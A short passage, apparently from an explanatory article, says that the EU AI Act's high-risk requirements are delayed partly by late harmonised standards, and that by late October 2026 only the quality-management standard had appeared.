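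The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. If a provider follows the official harmonised standards, its system is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by late October 2026, and the others were still in development.
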